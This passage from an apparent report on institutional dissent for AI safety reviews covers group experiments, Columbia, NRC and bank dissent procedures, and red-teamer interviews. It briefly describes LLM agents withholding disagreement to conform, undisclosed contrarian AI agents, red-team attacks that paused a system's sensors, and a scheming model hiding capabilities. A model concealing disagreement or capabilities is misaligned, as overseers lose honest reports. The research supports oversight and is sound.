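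It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the devil's advocate. Most participants saw at least one of its messages, but nearly all of them also saw summaries, and the experiment had no condition with only one kind of message. Some of the gain may also have come from helping people to agree, because a group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with a facilitator were far more likely to vote unanimously. The participants also disagreed from the start, because each person's facts pointed to a different candidate, so a like-minded safety team would be a harder test.

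Neither experiment gave participants a reason to fear speaking up. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tried to create one in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*. They formed 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior", gave the junior a different view of what the company needed, and told her that the seniors would decide on her bonus. Each group held one discussion without AI and one in which GPT-4o contributed every eight turns. In half the groups, GPT-4o produced its own counterarguments. In the other half, it could also reword private messages from the junior and post them as its own, so that the seniors couldn't tell that a colleague disagreed with them.

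The relay made juniors feel less safe, although its designers had expected the opposite. On a seven-point scale, the juniors' average rating of psychological safety (how free they felt to disagree) was 4.25 without AI, 4.08 with the AI's own counterarguments and 3.17 with the relay. The seniors saw little reason to take the AI seriously. One said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." A junior whose real objection went through the system had to watch her colleagues dismiss it, and couldn't defend it without revealing that it was hers.

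Nemeth gave the same words to a sincere dissenter and an actor and found that the actor had less influence. Lee and colleagues presented sincere objections without the person who held them and found a similar loss of influence. This fits the idea that colleagues respond to a person who stands behind an objection, though the experiment had only twelve juniors in each AI condition and did not test sincerity directly. If a company protects critics by passing on their doubts anonymously, someone with standing probably needs to adopt each objection and answer questions about it.

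Juniors were more satisfied with the outcome when the AI made its own counterarguments (5.08) than with the relay (3.25), and some said they felt less alone. Yet about 80% of decisions across the experiment followed the seniors' preference, and Lee and colleagues report that the decisions stayed largely the same. This resembles the relief that critics of devil's advocacy warn about, because people were happier with a process that changed very little. The tasks had no right answer, so it is impossible to say whether the seniors should have given way.

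Researchers have placed undisclosed contrarian AI agents in groups of people to find out how the discussion changes. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), participants recognised the contrarian agent only 23.7% of the time. *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025) reports that such agents strengthened the links between claims and evidence. But in *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), an undisclosed contrarian lowered satisfaction and psychological safety without improving creative performance. Constant opposition evidently strains a group even when its members don't know the critic is a machine. A safety review couldn't use a hidden agent in any case, because the objection record has to show who objected.

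A developer might also have several AI agents review a safety case together, without people in the discussion. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, studied when such a team can recover from a wrong majority. In their model, an agent that disagrees with the visible majority hides its disagreement and goes along with probability c. If it goes along, it then comes to believe the majority's answer with probability a. When agents state their disagreement, others may reconsider, and γ is the net rate at which this moves them towards the right answer. When almost everyone is wrong, the few who are right gain ground only if (1 − c)γ is greater than ca, so discussion can help the team recover only if c is below γ/(γ + a).

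When a is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, as in one of the paper's illustrations, the limit is about 55%. If agents withhold more than that share of their disagreements, the wrong answer wins. If a rises to 0.9, the limit falls to 40%. Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine language models by comparing what each agent told the group with what it answered in private. Instructing agents to answer honestly reduced withholding and increased the benefit of discussion, while instructing them to value cohesion had the opposite effect. Models that reason at length before answering withheld less but adopted the majority's view more quickly, and they often gained more from discussion with the reasoning switched off. A panel of strong models can therefore fail as critics even if each one states its disagreements openly. However, the agents could exchange only a recommendation and at most one clue per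 round, and arguing over a safety case gives them many more ways to persuade each other.

### Careers, deadlines and secrets

In the experiments comparing sincere and assigned critics, the experimenters made sure that the sincere dissenter spoke. Nemeth and her colleagues, for example, scripted the dissenter's lines. At an AI developer, a person with doubts may have a mortgage, unvested shares and a manager who wants to launch, and may say nothing. Without an appointed critic, then, there may often be no dissent at all, and appointed critics have a good record compared with no dissent. Lee and colleagues came closest to giving dissenters something to lose, but their junior participants risked only a small bonus in a twenty-minute chat with people they would never have to work with again.

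Short sessions also reveal little about how people respond when the same critic objects repeatedly over a long period. Chiang's groups judged only eight defendants together, and some had begun to ignore the machine before they finished because it repeated itself. A standing critic, like the Israeli unit mentioned earlier, has to keep colleagues listening for years. They may stop listening sooner than they would with an experimental advocate, or the critic may build a reputation that a stranger would lack. Field studies of team conflict and of speaking up at work can follow people for that long, but without the control of an experiment.

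Participants in these experiments could tell the group everything on their sheets, and the sheets listed only relevant facts. Secrecy can prevent such sharing at a developer, where a reviewer may not have permission to see how another team trained the model, and the colleague who knows may not have permission to tell her. The engineer also has no sheet that lists the package server as relevant, so she has to notice that herself.

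The design of laboratory tasks also makes dissent look more useful than it would be in a real review. In the 2006 experiment, researchers designed the task so that the choice most groups drifted towards was wrong, which meant that almost anything that disturbed their agreement was likely to help. If serious flaws are as rare as in the earlier false-alarm example, most objections to a release will disturb a group that was right. Chiang and colleagues included cases in which the AI's advice was correct as well as cases in which it was wrong, but the hidden-profile experiments measure only the errors that dissent prevents, not the sound decisions it delays.

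## Dissent procedures in spaceflight, nuclear regulation, banking and intelligence

In January 2003, a group of engineers had doubts about a NASA spacecraft in flight, but they also faced career risks, a tight schedule and military secrecy. Investigators later collected their e-mails and meeting notes, which document pressures that laboratory experiments leave out. Official records of this kind are biased, however, because governments hold inquiries after disasters, when the critics usually turn out to have been right. Nobody investigates a sound launch that a mistaken engineer delayed for a month. The records are therefore good evidence of how organisations lose valuable objections, but not of how often objections are valuable.

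### Engineers' requests during Columbia's last flight

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and broken the heat shield on the front edge of the left wing. Film analysts noticed the strike on the second day of the flight. It was larger than any they had seen, and no camera had caught it clearly, so they asked managers to get pictures of the wing from outside NASA.

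NASA and its contractors formed a Debris Assessment Team to analyse the strike, and its engineers asked for pictures too. These requests led two shuttle managers to approach the military. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, then tried to find out who had a "requirement" for the pictures. None of the managers she asked had one, and she didn't ask the engineers analysing the strike. NASA withdrew its request to the military within 90 minutes of making it.

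The engineers now heard that they would get pictures only if they had a "mandatory need". When investigators asked what that meant, most shrugged. They needed pictures to find out how bad the damage was, but they had to show it was bad before anyone would get them pictures. The Board concluded that NASA had inverted the burden of proof, because engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. The engineer in the hypothetical AI company would face the same problem if she had to demonstrate a leak through the package server before anyone let her test for one.

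Ham pointed out that turning the shuttle towards the cameras to get the pictures would interrupt the crew's science experiments, but that matters little beside seven lives. According to notes that the Board obtained, she also said that nobody could do anything about damage even if they saw it. This is a better argument, because the earlier calculations about false alarms assumed that a delay lets someone repair the flaw, and a warning that nobody can act on isn't worth much. But the managers had not checked whether a repair or rescue was possible. After the accident, NASA judged that astronauts could easily have inspected the wing on a spacewalk, and it studied whether the crew could have been saved by sending the shuttle Atlantis to collect them or by patching the wing with materials on board. The managers also assumed that the pictures would be poor, although nobody in the mission's chain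 of command had the security clearance to know what military cameras could do.

Rodney Rocha, the NASA engineer who co-led the debris team with a contractor, wrote an e-mail that called the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" and cited the agency's posters telling staff to speak up if something wasn't safe. He printed it and showed it to a colleague but never sent it. He told the Board he had not wanted to bypass the chain of command. Other team members expected ridicule from peers and managers if they pressed the point. Shuttle managers said afterwards that engineers with a safety concern had an obligation to raise it. The Board answered that managers had perhaps a greater obligation to create ways for engineers to do so.

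The engineers also weakened their own case. They estimated the damage with a program called Crater, although the foam was about 400 times larger than the objects it could model. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the heat-shield tiles, but the engineers used their judgment to discount this. They noted the size mismatch at the bottom of a crowded slide. Their briefing took 40 minutes, but the mission's managers got a three-minute version that discussed almost none of the assumptions. The managers heard from the team that there was no threat to the flight, even though the team's members still believed that pictures were necessary.

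### NASA's safety staff and its formal dissent procedure

NASA already employed people to question decisions like this one. Safety representatives attended the meetings but said little, and when the agency's highest-ranking safety official heard about a possible request for pictures, he deferred to the shuttle managers. The Board attributed this passivity partly to how safety work was funded. NASA programmes bought safety services from the agency's regional centres, so the shuttle programme paid the people who were supposed to check it. One division chief at the Johnson Space Center advised the programme on safety and also ran the pre-launch safety review, where he was supposed to assess his own work independently. Safety staff could either approve the engineers' work or argue in a committee where the other side nearly always had more information and analysts.

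The Board recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. The authority would decide what counted as an anomaly, verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch, and have the sole right to grant waivers, which are permissions to fly without meeting a technical standard. Control over waivers mattered a great deal because managers had granted them for 3,233 of the 4,222 items on NASA's critical items list whose failure could destroy the shuttle and its crew. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. A critic who controls waivers can insist that the programme either meet its own standard or persuade her that it need not, so she doesn't need to forbid a launch outright.

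NASA did create technical authorities, and NASA (2023) lists three kinds: engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health. They are not always as separate from the projects as the Board wanted. According to NASA's *Technical Authority Process*, a set of slides archived in 2008, the project manager in some cases had to agree to the appointment of the engineering authority, who could also serve as the project's systems engineering manager. One reason for this arrangement is that an engineer inside the project knows more about it than a visitor from headquarters, but an engineer who needs the manager's agreement to get the job has a motive to stay on good terms with the manager.

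The technical authorities also guide employees through a procedure called Formal Dissent. NASA (2020) describes it in its governance handbook, which was last amended in December 2023 and set to expire in January 2025. An employee who disagrees with a decision can decide to agree after all, disagree but support it fully, or ask for her dissent to go on record. If she chooses to dissent, she and the people she disagrees with write down together which facts they agree on, where they differ and what each side recommends, and they present this jointly to the next level of management. If she loses, she can appeal level by level up to the head of NASA. A manager who overrules her must explain why to her and to higher-level managers.

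A joint statement of facts would probably have helped Rocha, because it would have required Ham and the engineers to meet, and she would have learned within minutes who wanted the pictures and why. But the procedure has gaps. It does not suspend the disputed decision during an appeal, although the head of a NASA centre can ask for a fast hearing. The handbook reasonably requires a "clear and sound rationale" and rules out vague opposition, but a manager could have called Rocha's doubt vague precisely because he had no pictures. The procedure also starts only when an employee asks for it, and Rocha, who would not send an e-mail, might never have asked.

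The evidence since then is discouraging. In February 2026, NASA published a report on the troubled 2024 test flight in which Boeing's Starliner spacecraft carried two astronauts to the International Space Station. Scientific American quoted Jared Isaacman, the head of NASA, as saying that the most troubling failure was in "decision-making and leadership", not hardware. Roberto (2026), in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, sees many of the barriers to dissent that he and his colleagues found when they studied Columbia. According to NASA's summary of its annual report, the agency's outside safety panel counted technical authority among the sources of NASA's biggest challenges in 2025. An appeals procedure and three technical authorities were evidently not enough to prevent the Starliner failures. They may have prevented others, but nobody has published a count of the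 dissents that NASA employees filed or of the decisions they changed.

### What happened to dissenters at the nuclear regulator

At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's nuclear power plants, the critics are engineers, inspectors and lawyers whom the agency itself pays and promotes. They have two formal procedures besides talking to a manager. *Chillin' at the NRC* (Lochbaum, 2015) explains that employees can use non-concurrence when they disagree with a draft the agency has asked them to review. A differing professional opinion challenges a position the agency has already adopted, and contractors can file one too. In the hypothetical AI company, the engineer would file a non-concurrence against the draft safety case. She would need a differing professional opinion if the company had long ago approved the test environment as isolated.

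Both procedures require managers to consider the objection and respond to it. The NRC tells its staff that non-concurrence strengthens the agency and can provide valuable ideas. But managers still make the decision, so the critic can only advise.

Few people use the stronger procedure. NRC (2014) counted 28 differing professional opinions since 2004, or two to three a year in an agency with thousands of employees. One dissenter withdrew, and the NRC issued 24 decisions, which leaves three cases open. The agency called the process sound. Its figures show that it responds to dissent, but not whether it learns from it, because they don't include how many of the 24 decisions favored the dissenter. It is also unclear whether the number of cases is small because staff settle most disagreements informally or because they keep quiet.

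In a survey of the whole NRC, 15% of employees said they would be unwilling to file a differing professional opinion. The NRC found this encouraging, but it is less encouraging for a safety review. When only one person knows about a flaw, as with the package server, a 15% chance that she won't use the procedure means a 15% chance that nobody reports the flaw through it. The true risk could be higher, since most employees who answer such a survey have no objection to file and are guessing how they would behave.

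NRC employees who had used the dissent procedure gave a much more negative account. Utility Dive reported on an internal NRC study of reprisals that included surveys of these employees from 2013 and 2016. In 2016, every respondent felt excluded from work and passed over for promotion. The group must have been small, since few people file, and we can't tell from their answers what their managers intended. Still, the unanimity is hard to dismiss, and the study was written by an insider. Renee Pedersen, who wrote it, had managed both dissent procedures for many years before she retired, according to Lochbaum (2018) in *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*.

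The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* was less critical. The auditors considered non-concurrence valuable and found that staff generally carried it out as intended, with room for improvement. The audit covered a different procedure from the survey and addressed a different question, so the two don't contradict each other. An agency can log every objection and answer it on time, yet still pass over the objector for interesting assignments. To detect this, an AI developer would have to track objectors' pay, projects and promotions over several years, as well as audit its objection records.

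The NRC began reviewing both procedures in March 2018, two months after Pedersen's study circulated. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) reported the results that November. Seven years later, the main outside complaint was about speed. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank that promotes advanced reactors, urged the agency to handle differing professional opinions faster, let the parties settle a case without escalating it, and scale its responses to the safety significance of the dispute.

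Quicker answers would suit dissenters too, and a trivial objection should take less time than a grave one. But if the reviewed team grades the importance of objections, it can give a serious one a quick reply and treat it as settled. During Columbia's flight, a safety manager heard that the foam strike was "in-family", NASA's term for a familiar kind of problem, and a tile expert assured managers that it would mean only some maintenance after landing. Someone outside the team should do the grading, or the critic should be able to appeal against it.

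*Stifling Dissent*, by the watchdog organisation POGO, compares procedures like these across US government agencies and finds few public success stories. It distinguishes channels that only make leaders aware of a dissent from channels that lead to an investigation and a conclusion. Agencies with technical disputes are the most likely to have the second kind, such as the NRC's process for differing professional opinions. There may be more successes than are publicly known, because an agency that quietly corrects a draft has no reason to announce it.

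### Effective challenge in banks

Banks use statistical models to decide such things as how likely a borrower is to default. Much of the criticism of these models comes from validators, who are usually bank employees examining models their colleagues built. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and another US bank regulator issued guidance known as SR 11-7, which called for "effective challenge" of such models, which they said depends on incentives, competence and influence. The guidance became a common reference for designing internal criticism. On 17 April 2026, three agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, which keeps the term "effective challenge" but changes the conditions for it.

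| Condition | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Separation from the model's developers, well-designed pay, a supportive culture | Enough independence to stay objective |
| Competence | Technical knowledge and modelling skills | Expertise to conduct a critical and objective challenge |
| Influence | Explicit authority, stature, backing from senior management | Standing and influence to bring about change |

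Columbia's last flight shows that dissenters need expertise, access to decision-makers and independence, and that having one does not make up for lacking another. The debris engineers were inexperienced with Crater, the model used to predict damage, but they understood the wing better than the managers did. However, they had no influence. The safety representatives attended the right meetings, but they depended on the shuttle programme for funding and lacked the analysts to challenge it. An AI company that recruits a brilliant red team but gives it no access to the executive who decides will leave that team in the same position as the debris engineers.

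The change from incentives to independence makes the guidance less precise. An employee can work in a separate department and still have a personal reason to approve a model, such as a bonus that rises with the bank's profits. The new guidance mentions the conflicts of interest that arise when developers and validators answer to different managers with different incentives, but its definition of effective challenge leaves out pay. The agencies also state that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on the reviewers' place in the organisation. A separate department can indeed do careless work, but the Board found that the structure and funding of NASA's safety offices made rigorous work very difficult.

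Validators' power depends largely on the bank. Validation generally comes before a model's first use, but under the 2026 guidance, a bank with an urgent business need may start using the model earlier if it tells the people affected about the limitations and adds controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring. An AI developer could copy this compromise, for instance by releasing a model to a few customers while a reviewer finishes a test. Early use could also become routine, since most launches feel urgent to the people in charge of them. Internal auditors check whether the bank's model reviews are rigorous, without repeating the validators' work.

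The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not binding, and they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they may still act against unsafe practices. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the change as a move towards greater flexibility. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that banks and their suppliers had relied heavily on the old framework, so the separate validation teams set up under it will probably remain for a while.

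Banking offers AI developers a careful definition of effective challenge, the critic's job, but very little public evidence of how well it works. Banks don't normally publish their validators' objections or the models they rejected, so outsiders can't count the bad models that validators stopped or the good ones they delayed.

### Rival analysts and devil's advocates in intelligence

Intelligence agencies have gone furthest in appointing people to disagree. In 1976, George Bush, then director of central intelligence, commissioned outside specialists to write alternatives to the government analysts' estimate of the Soviet strategic threat. The group, which became known as Team B, was practicing what the group experiments called dialectical inquiry, except that its members believed the opposing case they wrote.

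Much of Team B's work was argument review. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprints extracts from its report and credits it with exposing lasting faults in American analysis, including mirror-imaging (assuming that Soviet leaders reasoned as Americans would) and judging each weapons programme separately from the rest. Team B couldn't overrule the official estimate, but its ideas spread. *Team B*, a retrospective that the group's leader, Richard Pipes, wrote ten years later, treats the episode as part of Washington's move away from the doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

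Team B's own forecasts were less reliable. *It's Time to Bench 'Team B'*, an opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, says that Team B expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers able to strike the United States by 1984, more than twice the actual figure of 235. Team B also claimed, without evidence, that Soviet engineers were developing a submarine that would be hard to detect. According to the same piece, the official estimate already overstated the threat, so Team B pushed it further from the truth. Critics who correctly identify a weak argument can still propose a wrong alternative, so an outside assessor's risk case needs as much scrutiny as the developer's safety case.

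According to the Los Angeles Times piece, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence blamed the choice of members, which had produced a flawed mix of political views and biases. The committee published its findings in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978). Che and Kartik's model predicts that advisers who disagree strongly will search hard for evidence but also hide more of the evidence that doesn't suit them. A developer should expect the same if it fills its red team entirely with people who expect disaster, or entirely with people who don't.

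Israel's devil's advocate unit, *Ipcha Mistabra*, belongs to military intelligence, the service whose assessments it questions. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a Channel 12 report that the head of the unit warned four times in the three weeks before 7 October 2023 that Hamas could soon start a confrontation. Unlike Rocha, he wrote directly to all the senior decision-makers, in both the army and the government, and did so twice in late September. Israel was still unprepared when Hamas attacked.

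Nemeth's experiments suggest that readers discounted the unit's disagreement because they knew its job was to disagree. But sincere dissenters, who had no such role, did no better. IDA, an American defence research institute, quotes an e-mail from a sergeant in Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence service, who warned shortly before the attack that "the sword is coming". A lieutenant colonel responded to her warnings by saying the scenario sounded imaginary to him. Dozens of intelligence reservists have since complained, in a letter covered by Ynetnews' *Israeli intelligence reservists allege IDF stuck in pre-October 7 mindset, demand accountability*, that the service clings to outdated ideas and stifles other views.

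Wyss (2024) warns in *The October 7 Attack* that several early "facts" about the failure turned out to be doubtful or false, including the belief that Israeli intelligence had received no warnings. The story of the four warnings rests on one television report. Officers would also have had some excuse for ignoring those warnings if the unit had already sent twenty like them in quieter years. Even then, the false-alarm calculation would favour a modest precaution, such as a higher state of alert along the border for a few weeks. None of these accounts describes a warning that obliged anyone to reply, run a check or take such a precaution.

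### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A critic in spaceflight or banking can often appeal to an agreed standard. NASA had a rule that no debris should strike the shuttle, and a bank can compare a model's forecasts with what borrowers later did. Someone who doubts that an AI system would refuse to help build a weapon has no comparable record of outcomes, and may first have to argue about which test would settle the question. Bank regulators themselves left generative AI, and AI agents that act on their own, out of their 2026 guidance because these systems are new and changing fast. According to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), the regulators plan to ask for information about them first.

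Engineers in older fields also know more of the ways their systems fail, though this protects them less than one might expect. Foam had struck the shuttle many times before Columbia's last flight in 2003, including a large piece two missions earlier. Each safe landing made the next strike look more normal, and NASA's reviewers approved further flights by repeating earlier assessments. In an e-mail during Columbia's flight, Ham called the argument for continuing to fly "lousy". AI developers know of fewer failures and have had less time to get used to them. Their problem is closer to intelligence work in one respect, because a scheming model, like a foreign army, might conceal what it can do.

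The NRC's dissenters work inside a body that can refuse a licence, and bank validators know that examiners may read their files. No US agency licenses frontier models, so a critic at an AI developer may have nobody outside the company with the power to act on her objection. Her position is closer to Rocha's at NASA than to an NRC inspector's. NASA built the mission's safety argument, judged it and flew the shuttle, and during the flight Rocha had no outside authority to take his e-mail to.

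The other large difference is how long systems and rules stay in use. SR 11-7 lasted fifteen years, and Columbia was on its 28th mission after more than two decades in service. Resolving a dispute after months can still be useful for a reactor that will run for decades, but an AI developer may have replaced the model by then. Of the decisions described here, the one about Columbia's wing had the pace of an AI release, with sixteen days between launch and scheduled landing. But a developer with doubts about a model can delay more easily than NASA could. Columbia could stay in orbit only as long as the crew had breathable air, whereas the developer can usually hold back an unreleased model until someone has run the test.

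## Interviews and surveys of people who red-team AI

Outsiders rarely see an AI developer's internal records the way the Columbia investigators saw NASA's, so researchers studying how developers treat their critics have mostly had to ask the critics. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) asked red teamers how they attack AI systems and what their employers do when an attack succeeds.

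### Seventeen red teamers in China

Ren and colleagues found their first participants through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, then asked them to suggest others. All 17 participants worked in China on generative AI that could harm its users. They included employees of technology companies, outsourced red teamers, university researchers, a product manager and a crisis management expert. Their average age was 26, only two were women, and more than half had been red teaming for less than a year. The first two interviews served mainly to improve the questions, so some counts cover only the other 15 interviews, which averaged 46 minutes. Two researchers coded the transcripts independently, and the team settled disagreements by discussion. Ren and colleagues describe resistance, mediocrity and inertia as three ways an organisation can weaken its red team.

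Resistance means refusing or delaying the changes needed to address a finding. Eleven participants said that red teaming began after developers had built the software, and four said it began just before public release. By then, a serious finding means expensive rework. One outsourced red teamer described testing weather-forecasting software. When his team got it to invent weather disasters, managers thought the results might make good publicity on social media. The team also broke into the system and paused the sensors that fed it. The managers were furious and ordered the attacks to stop, and he and his colleagues disabled the monitoring features that the attacks relied on. The flaw lay in the system's architecture, and the defenders could not repair it.

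Another outsourced red teamer said that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the blue team, which was defending the system, should win because this would save trouble later. Both men worked for outsourcing firms, which have clients to please, so their stories may not be typical of a developer's own staff. But an engineer who tested her own company's app for trying on clothes and make-up described similar tension. Her colleagues joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides. Early results also fell short of Apple's App Store standard, which put everyone under pressure, though she could at least point to a standard enforced from outside the company.

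The researchers use "mediocrity" to mean fixing only what might get the company into trouble. At a social media company, four red teamers tested a bot that comments on users' posts. They divided a list of banned keywords among themselves and discussed only what was on it. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the bot would repeat them. Such lists make results easy to check, but a system can give dangerous advice without using a banned word. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a red team's instructions limit the harms it can find. A participant from an online retailer explained the motive for mediocrity. She said her company aimed to be "the second least" compliant in its industry, because regulators would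 go after the worst offender and the safest company would lose out on customer experience.

Inertia means that the red team finds little because its working conditions discourage a proper search. One participant said that red teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to choose attacks that the training already defends against. The expert on the government chatbot said that his manager told the team to use their imaginations and skip any attack already documented online, on the assumption that the engineers would have fixed it, although testing such assumptions is part of a red team's job.

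A university researcher gave the warning about knowing the developers too well, so it is weaker evidence than an insider's account of his own blind spots would be. The warning fits the earlier calculation about reviewers who miss the same flaws. But inside knowledge also helps, as it helped the engineer who doubted the package server.

### Skills and status

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or reuse collections of adversarial prompts. All had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. Twenty saw red teaming as a search through a vast space of possible prompts for many varied attacks that work. The other two, who came from language processing, saw it as a classification problem, such as detecting hate speech or contradictions and scoring the results against labels. Nineteen worked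 on single-message attacks, which would miss failures that appear only after a long conversation. A team that recruits from one discipline may therefore adopt that discipline's idea of what counts as a failure.

Majumdar and colleagues would add policy experts to look for conflicts with regulation, ethicists to look for conflicts of values, and subject specialists to judge real-world effects. They cite research in which most employees who did red teaming had limited knowledge of languages, law, history or ethics. After more than 80 operations on over 100 products, Microsoft's red team also emphasised the value of subject expertise and cultural knowledge in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025).

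Subject experts can also fail to anticipate how people will behave with a product. One of Ren's participants worked on an AI therapy product for which psychologists had supplied standard questionnaires. The questionnaires were sound, but users often found them confusing or unsatisfying when they came from an AI, and impatient users resisted the long ones. Another participant's company filled part of its red team with unusually aggressive users, who know how people misuse a system but presumably not how its software works.

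Employers also differ in how they hire red teamers. In *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025) distinguish professionals hired for their expertise, outsourced contractors who follow structured guidelines for hourly or per-task pay, gig workers paid by the task, and unpaid volunteers. Volunteers depend least on the company, and some know from experience how a system affects people like them. Contractors may be less attached to a design than employees who work alongside its makers, but their firm depends on the company for future contracts. Neither Ren's interviews nor the essay by Zhang, Suh and colleagues compares what employees and contractors find in the same system, so choosing between them depends on reasoning about incentives and access.

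Rank may matter as much as the type of contract. Ren and colleagues describe a government project with six junior red teamers and seventeen senior engineers on the blue team. In another organisation, the entire red team was four part-time interns. Interns can be excellent at breaking a chatbot, and being new to it may help them. But an intern who reports a flaw in the architecture has little of the standing that bank regulators expect a critic to have, especially when challenging the engineer who designed it.

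### When critics join and how long they stay

Ren and colleagues recommend red teaming throughout development, because acting on criticism costs less before a company has invested money in a design. Majumdar and colleagues would start even earlier, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all, and continue until the company retires the system. During design, for example, a red team would check that the plans include ways to monitor and control the system, since these are harder to add later.

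However, critics who join at the start get to know the developers and their defences, as the university researcher warned. They may also defend choices they helped to make. Several of Ren's participants already attacked a system and then proposed repairs. A company could get some of the benefits of both early criticism and independence by having one group question the plans and another, which has not worked on the defences, attack the product before release. Nobody in these interviews described such an arrangement.

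There is less evidence on tenure. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) studied people who moderate online content, label data or red-team AI. Red teamers described their methods as intuitive and developed over time, which is a reason to keep experienced people. But another worker said that frequent exposure to harmful material had hardened them and could cloud their judgement, which supports rotating people out. Neither remark shows how long a red teamer should stay. There are also few long-serving red teamers to ask. In the interviews by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, six people had about two years' experience, seven had one year, and many had only a few months.

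### Distress from playing the attacker

The AURA study is also the main source of figures on wellbeing. In the summer of 2023, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 67 people and interviewed 22. Only nine of those surveyed did any red teaming, and five of the nine also did other content work. The red teamers' median exposure to content was 15 hours a week, in stretches of an hour and a half. Among all survey respondents, most spent 30 to 40 hours a week exposed to content.

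Across all 67 respondents, people who worked longer without a break tended to sleep worse. The correlation was 0.43, so the length of these stretches statistically accounts for about 18% of the variation in sleep quality. A single survey can't show that the work caused the bad sleep, and most respondents were moderators. On average, respondents rated their sleep between fair and good and said they rarely had nightmares or intrusive thoughts.

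The interviews suggest why a red teamer could suffer despite shorter hours. Red teamers have to think up harmful material themselves, whereas moderators see what others have produced. One participant read white supremacist blogs to learn the language used there so that the team could try it on a model. Zhang and colleagues found that the better people were at getting a model to produce harmful material, the worse they could feel about themselves. They describe this as moral injury, the distress that follows from acting against one's own values. One red teamer preferred a prepared list of prompts because it was reassuring not to have written them.

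Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that this active part makes red teaming a distinct hazard. They cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants showed signs of stress when giving electric shocks to a learner they knew wasn't real. They also quote Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who had done red teaming and wrote in the Boston Globe in 2024 that it "takes a deep emotional toll". Pendse and colleagues conducted no new interviews, and much of their argument relies on comparisons with other jobs, such as acting and conflict photography.

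*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports that participants in an early exercise at Anthropic generally enjoyed the task, and one called it "so fun". The organisers had warned them about the material, encouraged them to stay within their own tolerance for risk and paid them for their time instead of setting quotas. Participants in Ren's study had less protection. One said that staff at his company had to look after their own mental health. At another company, men who disliked testing for AI-generated pornography moved to other work or left, and managers gradually gave the job to women, whom they thought less likely to quit.

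*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) suggests warnings, breaks, the right to opt out and a choice of topics. Microsoft's red team also recommends letting people step away and get mental-health support. Offering therapy isn't always enough. Everyone in the AURA survey had access to professional support, but only five of the nine red teamers used it. Confidentiality can make informal support harder, because red teamers may not be free to tell friends what they have found. If red teamers can opt out, a manager needs to notice which topics everyone avoids, or those topics will go untested. This evidence mainly concerns hateful, violent or sexual material, and people who look for network flaws or signs of scheming may face quite different strains.

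### What happens to a finding

None of Ren's participants gave a figure for how often their findings led to changes, and the researchers did not calculate one. At Microsoft, the red team finds risks and the product teams fix them, which keeps red teamers from judging their own fixes but means a finding can get lost between teams. Majumdar and colleagues therefore call red teaming "performative" unless companies track each finding, rank it by risk, fix it and check that the fix has not caused a new problem.

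They also accept that a company need not fix every risk. The share of flaws repaired would therefore be a poor measure of a red team's influence. If a team reports 40 flaws and the company repairs 38, the repair rate is 95%, but the remaining two might be a way into the sensors and a flaw in the architecture. An objection record would show which findings the company did not fix and who accepted the risk.

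Interviews are a poor substitute for such a record, because people are describing their own usefulness. One of Ren's participants said that he came up with the idea of using ChatGPT to rewrite false stories in many versions, that the whole team adopted his method, and that the red team then began to lead the exercises instead of the blue team. This may all be true, but readers don't hear from the blue team. Similarly, the managers in the weather-forecasting story might have had a reason for stopping the attacks that the red teamer did not know or did not mention.

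People who red-team AI in industry have the most relevant experience but are also the hardest to interview. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues invited 76 people, and only three of the 16 who worked in industry agreed (19%), compared with 19 of the other 60 (32%). The researchers note that industry red teaming is often confidential. Zhang and colleagues avoided asking participants where they worked, which protected them but means readers can't tell whether any came from a leading AI developer. Ren's participants talked mostly about applications such as shopping, therapy and social media, so their experience may not apply to a dispute about whether a frontier model could help someone make a pathogen.

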